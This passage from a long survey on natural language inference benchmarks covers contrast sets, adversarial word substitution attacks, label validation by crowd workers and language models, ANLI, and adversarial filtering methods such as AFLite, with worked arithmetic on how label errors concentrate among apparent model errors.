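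By contrast, Llama 3.3 fell from 51.2% to 36.4%, dropping from first to last among the five models tested. The percentages are consistent with only 43 human-written and 44 generated groups, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a generated contrast set can replace a human-written one, even for comparing models.

### Changing the label or only the model's answer

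Researchers also use "counterfactual" for edits that change a model's answer, whether or not the correct label changes. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues point out that such edits can help explain a model's decisions, but contrast sets and label-changing training data need edits that change the correct label. When an edit changes a model's answer, the correct label may have changed too, or the model may have changed its answer for no good reason (fickleness). Only checking the correct label can show which happened. Contrast sets detect the opposite failure, in which a model keeps its answer although the correct label has changed (obstinacy).

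Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, count an edit as valid if the target model's answer changes. In their method, iFlip, a language model edits an item and the target model labels the result. If the answer is not the desired one, the language model gets feedback, such as the target model's confidence, and tries again. The best version changed BERT's answer for 82.6% of SNLI items when it edited the hypothesis and 66.0% when it edited the premise. Some of these edits may have changed BERT's answer without changing the correct label.

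Results from training on the edits suggest that many do not work as label-changing examples. Wang, Wang and Feldhus trained models with and without these edits and tested them on human-revised SNLI items. The table gives accuracy in percent. iFlip has a range because it has several kinds of feedback.

| Added training items | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 33.9 |
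| Human-written | 50.9 | 57.0 |
| iFlip | 27.0–33.0 | 33.8–36.9 |

Wrong labels could plausibly explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this directly. The model without added items was also weak, scoring only 40.9% on ordinary SNLI items.

### Whether fixing one failure worsens the other

Training a model to ignore small edits could also make it ignore edits that change the label. In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested this in a pilot experiment with FreeLB. This training method makes small, gradient-guided changes to the word vectors and keeps the original label. They compared models trained with and without FreeLB on items edited by TextFooler, where the label should stay the same, and on items revised by people, where the label changed. The table gives accuracy in percent, without and then with FreeLB.

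| Dataset | Model | TextFooler items | Revised items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 48.6 → 56.1 | 73.0 → 71.4 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 55.1 → 58.1 | 75.2 → 74.6 |
| IMDb | BERT | 88.7 → 91.9 | 89.8 → 87.7 |
| IMDb | RoBERTa | 93.9 → 95.2 | 93.0 → 92.6 |

All four comparisons suggest a trade-off, but the losses are small. Even if the SNLI test used all 1,600 of Kaushik and colleagues' revised items, BERT's loss is 26 items and RoBERTa's is about 10. The scores without FreeLB also match the paper's later results for the best of five learning rates, chosen on the revised items themselves. If the learning rates for the FreeLB models were not chosen the same way, the comparison exaggerates their loss.

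Chen, Ji and Evans provide stronger evidence from MultiNLI. They attacked models by replacing words with synonyms, which should keep the label, and by replacing one word with an antonym, which should change it. The table shows each attack's success rate in percent. SAFER randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training, while A2T trains on adversarial examples.

| Model | Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
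|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT | A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| BERT | SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT | Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa | A2T | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER made both models clearly more obstinate, but A2T reduced fickleness with almost no change in obstinacy. When Chen, Ji and Evans added or removed negation instead of using antonyms, they found no significant trade-off on MultiNLI. Whether reducing fickleness increases obstinacy therefore depends on the training method and on the edits in the test.

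SAFER's choice of synonyms may be part of the cause. In these experiments, it treated words with similar vectors as synonyms, but opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. A model trained on such replacements with the original label learns to ignore some edits that change the correct label.

The "balanced" method in the table trains the model to treat synonym edits as close to the original and antonym edits as far from it. This reduced both failures, though it protected less against synonym edits than SAFER did. The training and the test used the same kind of antonym replacement, so the model may have learned to react specifically to antonyms. Nobody checked the antonym labels individually, and Chen, Ji and Evans acknowledge that some replacements leave the label unchanged. For example, "the weather is great, we should go out and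 have fun" entails that we should do something outdoors, and it still does if "great" becomes "bad".

Newer language models can also miss small edits that change the correct answer. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six of them on programming problems. When the prompt kept a name that gave the problem away, the models still solved 85% of the problems on average after much of the description was removed, but they changed their solutions to match only 54% of the edits that reversed the meaning of a word. Hiding the name made them more likely to follow these edits, but less able to solve problems with missing details.

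## Checking that the label survived the edit

Most of the methods described so far record a label before independent readers have seen the edited item. A few wrong labels change a score on the whole set only slightly, but they can spoil a set that contains only the items a model appears to get wrong.

### Why model errors attract label errors

Suppose a program makes 1,000 edits that should preserve the label, but 5% of them change it. Suppose also that the target model gives the true answer 90% of the time, whether or not the label changed.

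| | Items | Model gives the true answer | Model gives another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label is still right | 950 | 855 | **95** |
| Recorded label is now wrong | 50 | **45** | 5 |

The bold numbers are items on which the model disagrees with the recorded label. The model is wrong on 95 of them, and the label is wrong on the other 45. A builder who keeps only the model's apparent errors collects these 140 items, of which 32% are mislabelled, so the validity rate falls from 95% in the pool to about 68% in the set. The remaining five mislabelled items can only raise the mislabelled share, because with three labels a model can miss both the true label and the recorded one.

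If *e* is the share of edits that change the label and *a* is the model's accuracy, the mislabelled share of the apparent errors is at least

$$\frac{ea}{ea+(1-e)(1-a)}.$$

Suppose an edit changes the correct label in 5% of examples, but the old labels are kept. For a model with 60% accuracy on the correct labels, 7% of the apparent errors are then right answers marked wrong. This share rises to 32% at 90% accuracy and 72% at 98%, because a more accurate model makes fewer real errors and answers more of the mislabeled examples correctly.

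The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on items whose correct label changed as on the others. An obstinate model would hide some of the label errors. If it gave the new correct label for only half of the changed items, 25 of its 120 apparent errors (21%) would come from mislabelled items. The crowd-edited film reviews mentioned earlier show the same concentration of label errors among apparent model errors in real data.

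Several independent readers can remove most of the bad items. Suppose five people label each of the 140 items, and the builder keeps an item if at least four of them choose the recorded label. If each person picks the true label 80% of the time and the votes are independent, a valid item passes with probability

$$5(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5\approx 0.74.$$

About 70 of the 95 valid items would remain, and fewer than one of the 45 mislabelled ones. The check would require 700 judgements and discard about a quarter of the valid items. Real votes are less independent than this calculation assumes, because a sentence that misleads one reader often misleads others.

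### Adversarial GLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied a check of this kind to many attacks at once. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, covers five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. Three of the tasks are forms of NLI: MultiNLI, RTE and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. The items come from 14 methods:

- **Word-level:** TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger (which adds typing errors), SememePSO (which takes replacements from a database of word meanings) and CompAttack (which combines the other approaches).
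- **Sentence-level:** SCPN, another syntactic attack called T3, rewriting rules from a fact-checking study, Naik and colleagues' tautologies, and random web addresses and user names.
- **Human-crafted:** Naik and colleagues' number test, templates from a testing method called CheckList, ANLI, and Jia and Liang's distracting sentences.

Wang and colleagues put the output of the word-level and syntactic attacks through three filters:

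1. **Transfer.** Each attack targeted BERT, RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models. An edit stayed in only if it also misled the other two.
2. **Similarity.** They discarded word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, they kept the edits that an automatic measure scored as closest to the original.
3. **Human labels.** Five crowd workers labelled each remaining item. At least four had to agree, and their label had to be the original one.

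Workers qualified by labelling at least 85% of 20 ordinary items correctly. For MultiNLI, 33 out of 100 did so.

Only about 10% of the generated items kept their original label with at least four votes. Most of the other 90% never reached an annotator, although Wang and colleagues say that these items either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Among the word-level attacks on MultiNLI, on average 41% failed the transfer filter and 39% failed the similarity filter. A further 9% lacked four matching votes, and on 5% the workers agreed on a different label. The transfer filter doesn't test whether a label is valid, because an edit that misleads BERT but not RoBERTa may still have a correct label.

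A fairer validity rate counts only the items that people judged. The last two columns below follow from the filter rates that Wang and colleagues report for MultiNLI.

| Attack | Success before filtering (%) | Successful edits that reached annotators (%) | Share of those that annotators confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 69.4 | 19.7 | 65 |
| SememePSO | 78.5 | 19.3 | 23 |
| TextFooler | 61.5 | 10.9 | 22 |
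| BERT-Attack | 65.0 | 19.6 | 20 |
| CompAttack | 68.6 | 26.8 | 17 |

TextBugger does best, probably because readers can still recognize a misspelled word such as "mathcing", whereas a replacement word may change the meaning. The rate for TextFooler is far below the 85% agreement that Jin and colleagues measured. One reason is the four-vote requirement. Another is that these edits had all misled three models, and label errors should be more common among such edits. Ordinary ambiguity also lowers the rate. The majority vote of the qualified workers matched the gold label on only 85 of 100 unedited MultiNLI items.

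Agreement was much higher among the items that survived, with Fleiss's kappa on MultiNLI rising from 0.33 to 0.67. Wang and colleagues also report that a randomly chosen annotator matched the majority 89% of the time, but this is weak evidence of quality, since requiring at least four matching votes out of five already guarantees an average of at least 80%.

Wang and colleagues exempted the human-crafted items and the added distractions from the filters because they considered these valid by definition or already checked by people. These exempt items make up 773 of the 1,864 test items in the MultiNLI part. Naik and colleagues' annotators had confirmed only 91% of the number items they sampled, so perhaps 17 of the 194 such items in AdvGLUE have a wrong label.

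The paper reports accuracy on word-level and sentence-level edits only as averages over tasks. For DeBERTa, the best model overall, these averages were 63 to 75% on the five word-level attacks, 57% on syntactic changes and 47% on distractions. For BERT they were 32 to 46%, 45% and 24%. The paper reports separate scores for the human-crafted MultiNLI items, and subtracting these from the totals gives a range for the 874 word-level and 603 sentence-level items combined. The table shows percent accuracy, with familiar genres before the slash and other genres after it.

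| Model (large versions) | Ordinary MultiNLI | AdvGLUE's MultiNLI items | Human-crafted: number test | Human-crafted: ANLI | Word- and sentence-level together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 / 85.6 | 28.7 / 27.1 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 29–31 |
| RoBERTa | 89.7 / 89.9 | 50.8 / 39.6 | 28.4 | 16.6 | 44–58 |
| ALBERT | 89.3 / 89.9 | 51.8 / 44.2 | 39.7 | 26.9 | 47–57 |
| DeBERTa | 91.0 / 90.9 | 58.4 / 52.5 | 52.1 | 22.8 | 56–64 |

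All four models did worse on the human-crafted items than on the automatic ones. Label errors cannot explain much of this gap on the number test, where at most about 9% of the labels are in doubt.

### Checking a sample

Five votes per item are too expensive for very large sets, so builders often check a sample instead. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, include the result of such a check in the score. They altered claims from FEVER, a dataset that requires a system to find evidence in Wikipedia and decide whether it supports or refutes a claim. They annotated about 100 altered claims per method without seeing the recorded labels. A claim counted as correct if it was grammatical, had the right label and met the rules of the task.

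Let $c_a$ be the share of correct claims from attack *a*, and $f_{s,a}$ the score of system *s* on that attack, between 0 and 1. The potency of the attack is

$$\mathrm{Potency}(a)=c_a\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}(1-f_{s,a}),$$

where *S* is the set of systems. Raw potency leaves out the factor $c_a$.

| Method | Raw potency (%) | Correct claims (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 |
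| Unedited test claims | 44.8 | 97.0 | 43.5 |
| SEARs, found on all development data | 57.8 | 62.5 | 36.2 |
| SEARs, found on a tenth of that data | 53.9 | 55.0 | 29.7 |
| SEARs, taken from a sentiment task | 47.4 | 50.0 | 23.7 |
| WordNet synonyms and back-translation | 65.6 | 34.0 | 22.3 |

The correction moves the synonym method from first place to last among the attacks, behind even the unedited claims. The gap between it and the SEARs in the row above is too small to be meaningful with samples of 100. The SEARs often failed by replacing "a" with "the" or deleting "only". Even the hand-written rules sometimes matched sentences that their writers had not foreseen. One rule turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

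Thorne and colleagues also define a system's resilience, its average score across attacks with more weight on those that produce more correct claims:

$$\mathrm{Resilience}(s)=\frac{\sum_a c_a f_{s,a}}{\sum_a c_a}.$$

A system called Transformer came first with 58.7%, ahead of NSMN with 51.1%, although NSMN had scored higher on ordinary FEVER data (64.0 against 57.0). Weighting by validity had little effect on this result, since the plain averages are 58.0% and 50.8%. Correcting for validity matters much more when ranking attacks than when ranking systems.

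Potency still overstates how many real errors an attack finds. In the example of 1,000 edits, the apparent error rate is 14% and 95% of the items have correct labels, so potency would be 13.3%. But the model was wrong on only 95 correctly labelled items, or 9.5%. Label errors cluster among the apparent model errors, while the formula assumes they are spread evenly. Measuring the share of correct labels on a sample of the apparent errors fixes this, because that share is about 68%, and 68% of 14% is 9.5%.

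A sample can also decide which groups of items to keep. Mikami and Yanaka (2026), in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, built a set called FoNLI around Japanese particles such as *mo* ("also") and *shika* ("only"). They started from 1,041 base items, partly from an older expert-written dataset, and had GPT-5.1 produce variants by changing only the content words. This gave 7,763 items. Three native speakers without training in linguistics then judged two variants of each base item, 2,082 in all, choosing between entailment, contradiction, neutral and "invalid". The last option was for ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences. What happened to the whole group depended on how often the majority confirmed the base item's label:

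| Variants confirmed | Action |
|---|---|
| Both | Keep the base item and all its variants |
| One | Inspect every item in the group by hand |
| Neither | Discard the base item and all its variants |

This left 5,737 items. The check kept 80% of the entailments but only 73% of the contradictions and 67% of the neutral items. Mikami and Yanaka also let the workers decide some cases on which linguists disagree, such as whether "Even Taro came" implies that somebody else came.

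The rule is good at finding a base item whose label ordinary speakers reject, since every variant shares the error, but it is much worse at finding a single bad variant. Each neutral base item had 15 variants, so if three were mislabelled, a random pair would include none of them 63% of the time, and the whole group could pass. The "invalid" option is useful because without it a worker who meets a nonsensical sentence has to pick one of the three labels.

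### Items with no single correct label

All these checks assume that a true label exists. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) tested this in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* by collecting 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets. They chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Several of the studies mentioned earlier take their items from the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI. Workers had to pass an entry test and then faced occasional hidden questions with known answers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

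| Premise (reworded) | Hypothesis (reworded) | Five original labels | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman with headphones on sits on a bench. | She is listening to music. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| At sunrise, someone glides along under a very large parachute. | The parachute is bringing them down safely. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

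Both items received the same original votes. With more votes, the headphones item has a clear answer that differs from its gold label, while the parachute item has no majority answer.

The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the relabeled SNLI items and 32% of the relabeled MultiNLI items. These items make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, not counting any errors among the items that Nie and colleagues did not relabel. A builder who edits MultiNLI items without changing any true labels would therefore start with about the 5% error rate assumed in the example above.

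Collecting more votes does not always produce a stable label either. A second group of 100 workers labelled a sample of the same items, and their majority matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items but only 86% of the MultiNLI items. Part of the disagreement comes from the instructions, which Chen and colleagues point out left ChaosNLI's workers to decide for themselves whether the two sentences describe the same event.

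Model accuracy fell from about 90% on the items people agreed on most to about 50% on those they agreed on least. A set of examples chosen because a model got them wrong will therefore include disputed items as well as mislabelled ones, and a check by five people won't remove all the disputed ones. If readers are evenly split between the recorded label and one other, at least four of the five will still choose the recorded label 19% of the time.

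A simple precaution is to edit only seed items whose annotators strongly agreed on the label. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) treats an item as having a single true label if at least 80 of its 100 votes agree. But when a label gets few votes, the count alone cannot show whether those votes were careless or reflect a minority reading that makes sense.

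*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separated labelling errors from genuine disagreement by asking annotators for reasons. Four annotators, mostly master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI. They could choose several labels per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

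In one item, the premise says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotators had given all three labels:

- **Entailment:** one annotator wrote "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". All four later rejected this, including its author, so the label is an error.
- **Neutral:** two annotators wrote that the text does not give a maximum price. Everyone accepted both explanations.
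- **Contradiction:** one annotator wrote that the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Two others accepted this, but its author no longer did, so it also counts as an error.

The rule is strict about withdrawn answers, which is why it rejected the contradiction label. It is lenient about repeated mistakes, since it keeps a label if the annotator misreads the item the same way a month later. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried peer approval, which would have kept the contradiction label for this item but rejected more labels overall.

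Before the second round, the 500 items had 878 labels in total, counting each distinct label once per item. The annotators withdrew 129 of these (15%), including a quarter of the contradictions, a fifth of the entailments and only 6% of the neutral labels. The remaining 749 still average 1.5 per item, so disagreement remained after the errors were removed. These items came from the most disputed part of MultiNLI, so the rates would be lower elsewhere.

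Collecting reasons is slow. Each annotator spent about 41 hours, which comes to 20 minutes of work per item. But the repeated judgements allowed *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) to use a statistical model that separates item difficulty from lasting differences between annotators.

The same procedure suggests a test for edited items. If readers who reject the recorded label can give a reason that others accept, a model that gives the same answer as those readers has not clearly made an error. The item then belongs in a separate group, or should be scored so that either label counts as correct.

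### Language models as checkers

A language model could label thousands of edited items for very little money. Whether it can replace human judges depends on how well it finds the bad labels, and overall agreement doesn't measure this. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, show the difference between overall agreement and finding bad labels. Their evidence is about grammar rather than NLI, since they use pairs of sentences in which one should be grammatically acceptable and the other should not.

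About 20 people had judged each of the 348 sentence pairs in Tang and Qu's English data. For 19 pairs, no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked the same pairs, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence separately. Tang and Qu compared the models with small panels drawn from the human judges, and scored both against the remaining judges.

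| Checker | Agreement with the human majority (%) | Share of rejected pairs found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 86.9 | 47 |
| Three judges | 91.9 | 46 |
| Five judges | 93.4 | 44 |
| Language models, choosing | 93.7–95.3 | 9–20 |
| Language models, rating | 81.2–90.1 | 38–52 |

The models that chose between sentences matched people's verdicts more often than a five-judge panel did, but found far fewer of the pairs whose labels people rejected. Both results are possible because bad labels are rare. A checker that approved every pair would match the majority verdict about 94.5% of the time and find no bad labels. A single judge finds more of them but also raises many false alarms, since people rejected the labels of only 16% of the pairs that one judge flagged.

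The detection rates are rough because there were only 19 rejected pairs, and the gap between 47% and 20% is about five pairs. The difference was much smaller on a Quebec French set with 112 rejected pairs, where the choosing models found 38 to 46% of them and one judge found 50%.

False alarms were more common on pairs that the tested models got wrong. Tang and Qu tested ten open models with up to 9 billion parameters on the English and French pairs. They used Gemini's ratings as the main filter and analysed only pairs whose labels people supported. The models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs that the filter flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting every flagged pair raised their average accuracy by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number at random did not change it. A test on Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points. The same sentences may be unusual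 for both the checker and the tested models, in which case the filter removes the items that would expose the models' errors.

Part of this gap is not specific to language models. Pairs that one human judge flagged were also 13.7 points harder, and pairs that three judges flagged were 21.7 points harder. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed after filtering, so the main harm is to the scores.

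Weber-Genzel and colleagues provide the closest NLI counterpart. They gave GPT-4 each premise and hypothesis with all the annotators' labels and explanations, and asked it how likely each explanation was to make sense. They then ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

| Method of ranking | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 15 | 14.7 |
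| GPT-3.5 | 21 | 17.6 |
| Number of ChaosNLI votes | 35 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4 | 46 | 31.3 |
| Approval by the other three annotators | 47 | 46.5 |

GPT-4 matched people at the top of the list but did worse further down, so its average precision was lower. At most 11 of its top 100 labels were the only valid label for their item. Most of its false alarms, at least 43, were on items with more than one valid label. Deleting whatever GPT-4 flags would therefore remove many disputed items along with the errors. Models tend to fail on disputed items, so deleting them would probably raise scores too, though for a different reason than in the grammar tests.

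In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had language models write the explanations as well as judge them. Four Llama and Qwen models justified nearly every label, averaging 2.87 to 3.00 labels per item compared with 1.76 for the human annotators. A model's ability to justify a label is therefore no evidence that the label is right. The models also scored explanations too high when they saw them one at a time, averaging 0.71 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages fell to between 0.50 and 0.73 when the models saw competing explanations for the same item.

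Discarding low-scoring explanations brought the models' labels closer to ChaosNLI's vote shares. Zuo and colleagues also found that a trained model predicted human vote shares better when they removed the errors flagged by a model from its training data than when they removed those flagged by people. Predicting vote shares is a different goal from confirming the label of each test item.

These NLI studies look at labels on unedited items. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues' result from the last section is a more direct warning about edited items, because the models they tried as judges missed many label changes that people had confirmed.

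Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to human judges instead of deleting them. Finding 46 errors took 100 labels with GPT-4's ranking and would take about 310 in random order. The other 83 errors were further down the list, so a builder who stopped after 100 labels would have missed almost two thirds of all the errors.

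## Using a model's answers to write or select items

Even if careful checking removes the wrong labels from a set of model errors, there is still the problem that the builder included the items because a particular model got them wrong. How much this matters depends on how much the builder used the model's answers to write or select items.

| Use of the model | Example | What its answers decide |
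|---|---|---|
| None | Contrast sets, HANS | Nothing |
| Exploration | Achard's edited contradictions | Which types of edit the writer uses |
| Answering each attempt | ANLI, TextFooler | When the writer or program stops, and which attempt enters the set |
| Filtering finished items | AFLite | Which existing items stay in the set |

Achard used a model's answers only for exploration, and never used the model's failure on an item as a reason to include it. This limits the tailoring to one model's faults that Gardner and colleagues wanted to avoid.

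### Writing against a model

The best-known NLI dataset written with a model in the loop is ANLI, which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected in three rounds. Each round worked like this:

1. A crowd worker received a premise, here a passage of several sentences, and a label. The task was to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would get wrong.
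2. The worker saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model chose the requested label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.
3. If the model chose another label, the worker explained why it might have failed, and two other people labelled the item. A third person broke ties, and Nie and colleagues discarded the item if the writer and the checkers still disagreed.
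4. After the round, they trained a stronger model on the new data and started again with new passages.

Workers earned a bonus for each confirmed error. The development and test sets contain only confirmed errors, while the training set also includes attempts that the model got right.

The first target model was BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second round used several RoBERTa models also trained on the first round's data and on FEVER. The program picked one at random for each attempt so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. For the third round, Nie and colleagues trained the RoBERTa models on the second round's data too, and added news, fiction, speech and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages.

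| Round | Attempts the model got wrong (%) | After verification (%) | Average number of attempts | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68 | 18.33 | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | 16.59 | 8.07 | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | 17.47 | 8.60 | 6.4 | 284 |
| All | 18.54 | 9.52 | 5.7 | 283 |

After the first round, confirmed errors were less than half as common, and workers needed almost twice as many attempts and 40 to 80% more time to produce each one. The small rise in the confirmed error rate in round 3 comes from the new kinds of text, since the rate on Wikipedia passages fell again, to 6.92%.

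Verification confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 but 49% in each later round. Some decline is expected, since label errors make up a larger share of a better model's apparent errors.

### What the workers wrote

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) examined what kinds of reasoning the items require. One linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development items, often giving an item more than one tag. The table gives the percentage of items with each tag.

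| Type of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic inferences, such as negation and comparison | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Tricky wording, such as wordplay and hints | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

Williams and colleagues expected numerical items to become rarer, because models trained on the first round's items should handle numbers better and workers would then fool them less often that way. The timing only partly fits, since the share barely changed in round 2, when the target models had already trained on round 1. It halved in round 3, when other kinds of text were added to the Wikipedia articles, which are often full of dates. The change of text may explain much of the drop.

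The linguist disagreed with the gold label on only 2.2 to 3.3% of the items, but some labels become wrong over time. One premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that remakes a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. This was an entailment when the worker wrote it in 2019, but a model that assumes the year is 2026 would be right to reject it.

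Workers writing against a model also avoided annotation artifacts that the model had already learned, but they introduced others. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored 29 to 33% on the three ANLI test sets, no better than guessing. When they trained it on only ANLI's hypotheses, it scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%.

Models may also have learned the habits of individual workers. Nie and colleagues reserved some workers' items for the test set. RoBERTa trained on all the data, including ANLI, scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on these workers' items. Without ANLI in its training data, it scored 31.1% and 31.4%. Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible, but BERT and XLNet trained on all the data also scored three to five points lower on these workers' items.

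### A score of zero by design

The first round's BERT model scores 0% on that round's test set because only items it got wrong could enter, so the score doesn't measure how often BERT makes mistakes. Selecting items this way also distorts comparisons with other models, as the accuracies (in percent) of two models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI show.

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
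|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

RoBERTa outscores BERT by about 4 points on MultiNLI and by 48 on round 1 of ANLI, where workers were trying to fool BERT. On rounds 2 and 3, where they were trying to fool RoBERTa models, it scores lower than BERT and well below the 33% expected from guessing. Training on ANLI doesn't fully remove this disadvantage. With the same training data, RoBERTa scored higher than XLNet on MultiNLI (91.0% to 89.6%) but lower on round 3 (44.4% to 48.3%).

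These models date from 2018 and 2019, so their scores are of historical interest, but selection affects newer models in the same way. A current model would also score zero on a test set built from its own errors.

### Filtering finished items

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", needs no writers. It starts with a finished dataset and deletes the items that are easiest to predict. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

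1. Train RoBERTa on a tenth of the training data, then use it to turn each of the other items into a vector.
2. Split these items at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on the vectors in one part and have it label the other part.
3. Give each item *i* a predictability score,

$$\tilde p(i)=\frac{\text{number of correct predictions for } i}{\text{number of all predictions for } i},$$

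   counting only classifiers that did not train on that item.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores and repeat, until too few items exceed a set threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

The procedure is based on the idea that a simple classifier should be able to infer an item's label only if the item contains an artifact. On SNLI, the procedure kept 182,000 of 550,000 items, and the accuracy of the best models fell from 92% to about 62%.

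However, the vectors come from a model that has already learned some NLI, so an item can get a high predictability score either because it contains a giveaway word or because the model has done the inference correctly. AFLite deletes both kinds of item.

### Eighteen models as filters

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of filter matters. They changed AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from training data, then used it to remove easy items from the validation sets of MultiNLI, SNLI and two question-answering datasets. They made a separate filtered version with each of 18 pretrained models and scored all 18 models on every version.

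Filtering with stronger models produced harder sets. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa.

The rankings also changed from one filter to the next, especially on the two NLI datasets. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually dropped several places and never rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the two copies separately, so the drop came from weaknesses the tested model shared with the filter, not just from its own chance mistakes. MERGE also tested related models and found no consistent bias of this kind, but in that test the related model only proposed words, and its errors did not determine which items stayed.

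Part of the instability is probably noise. With the strongest filters, all eighteen models scored between about 35 and 45% on the NLI sets, so adjacent scores were about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 items remained after filtering, each score would have a margin of error of about three points, and many models could change places by chance. Phang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but chance alone would not make models fall consistently when a related model is used as the filter.

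Stronger filters also kept more items on which the original annotators had disagreed, while the items AFLite removed in its first pass had very high agreement. A comparison on the filtered set therefore depends heavily on the most disputed labels. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more votes for such items and testing whether models can predict how the votes divide, because accuracy against a single majority label is a poor measure for them.

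### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that finding items that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. One of their objections is that adversarial selection rewards models that are "different without being better", because a model can do well either by making fewer errors than the model used to select the items or by making different ones.

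Suppose model A labels 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and the builder keeps the 100 that A got wrong. Model B is less accurate than A, and its errors are unrelated to A's. Model C correctly labels 20 of the items A got wrong and makes no new errors.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 items | Errors among the 100 kept items | Accuracy on the kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| B | 85% | 15 | 85% |
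| C | 92% | 80 | 20% |

C is the best model on the full set and clearly better than A, but B beats it by 65 points on the kept items. B's extra errors don't count there because A got those items right, so the filter removed them. Bowman and Dahl point out that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the data that the filter model was pretrained on. Phang and colleagues found that the scores of related models dropped, which suggests that this could work.

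Their other main objection is that selection can remove every item that tests a skill the filter model has already mastered, even if the task requires that skill. For example, if the filter model handles simple negation perfectly, the kept items might contain no simple negation, and a new model that can't handle it would not score any lower.

Bowman and Dahl would instead make ordinary test sets larger or harder and check their labels more thoroughly. They do see a use for competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems. ANLI's error rates during collection are close to such a measure, because they count failed attempts as well as successful ones. Nie and colleagues recommend these rates as a measure of model quality if the workers are equally good and the passages equally hard.

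### Using several models

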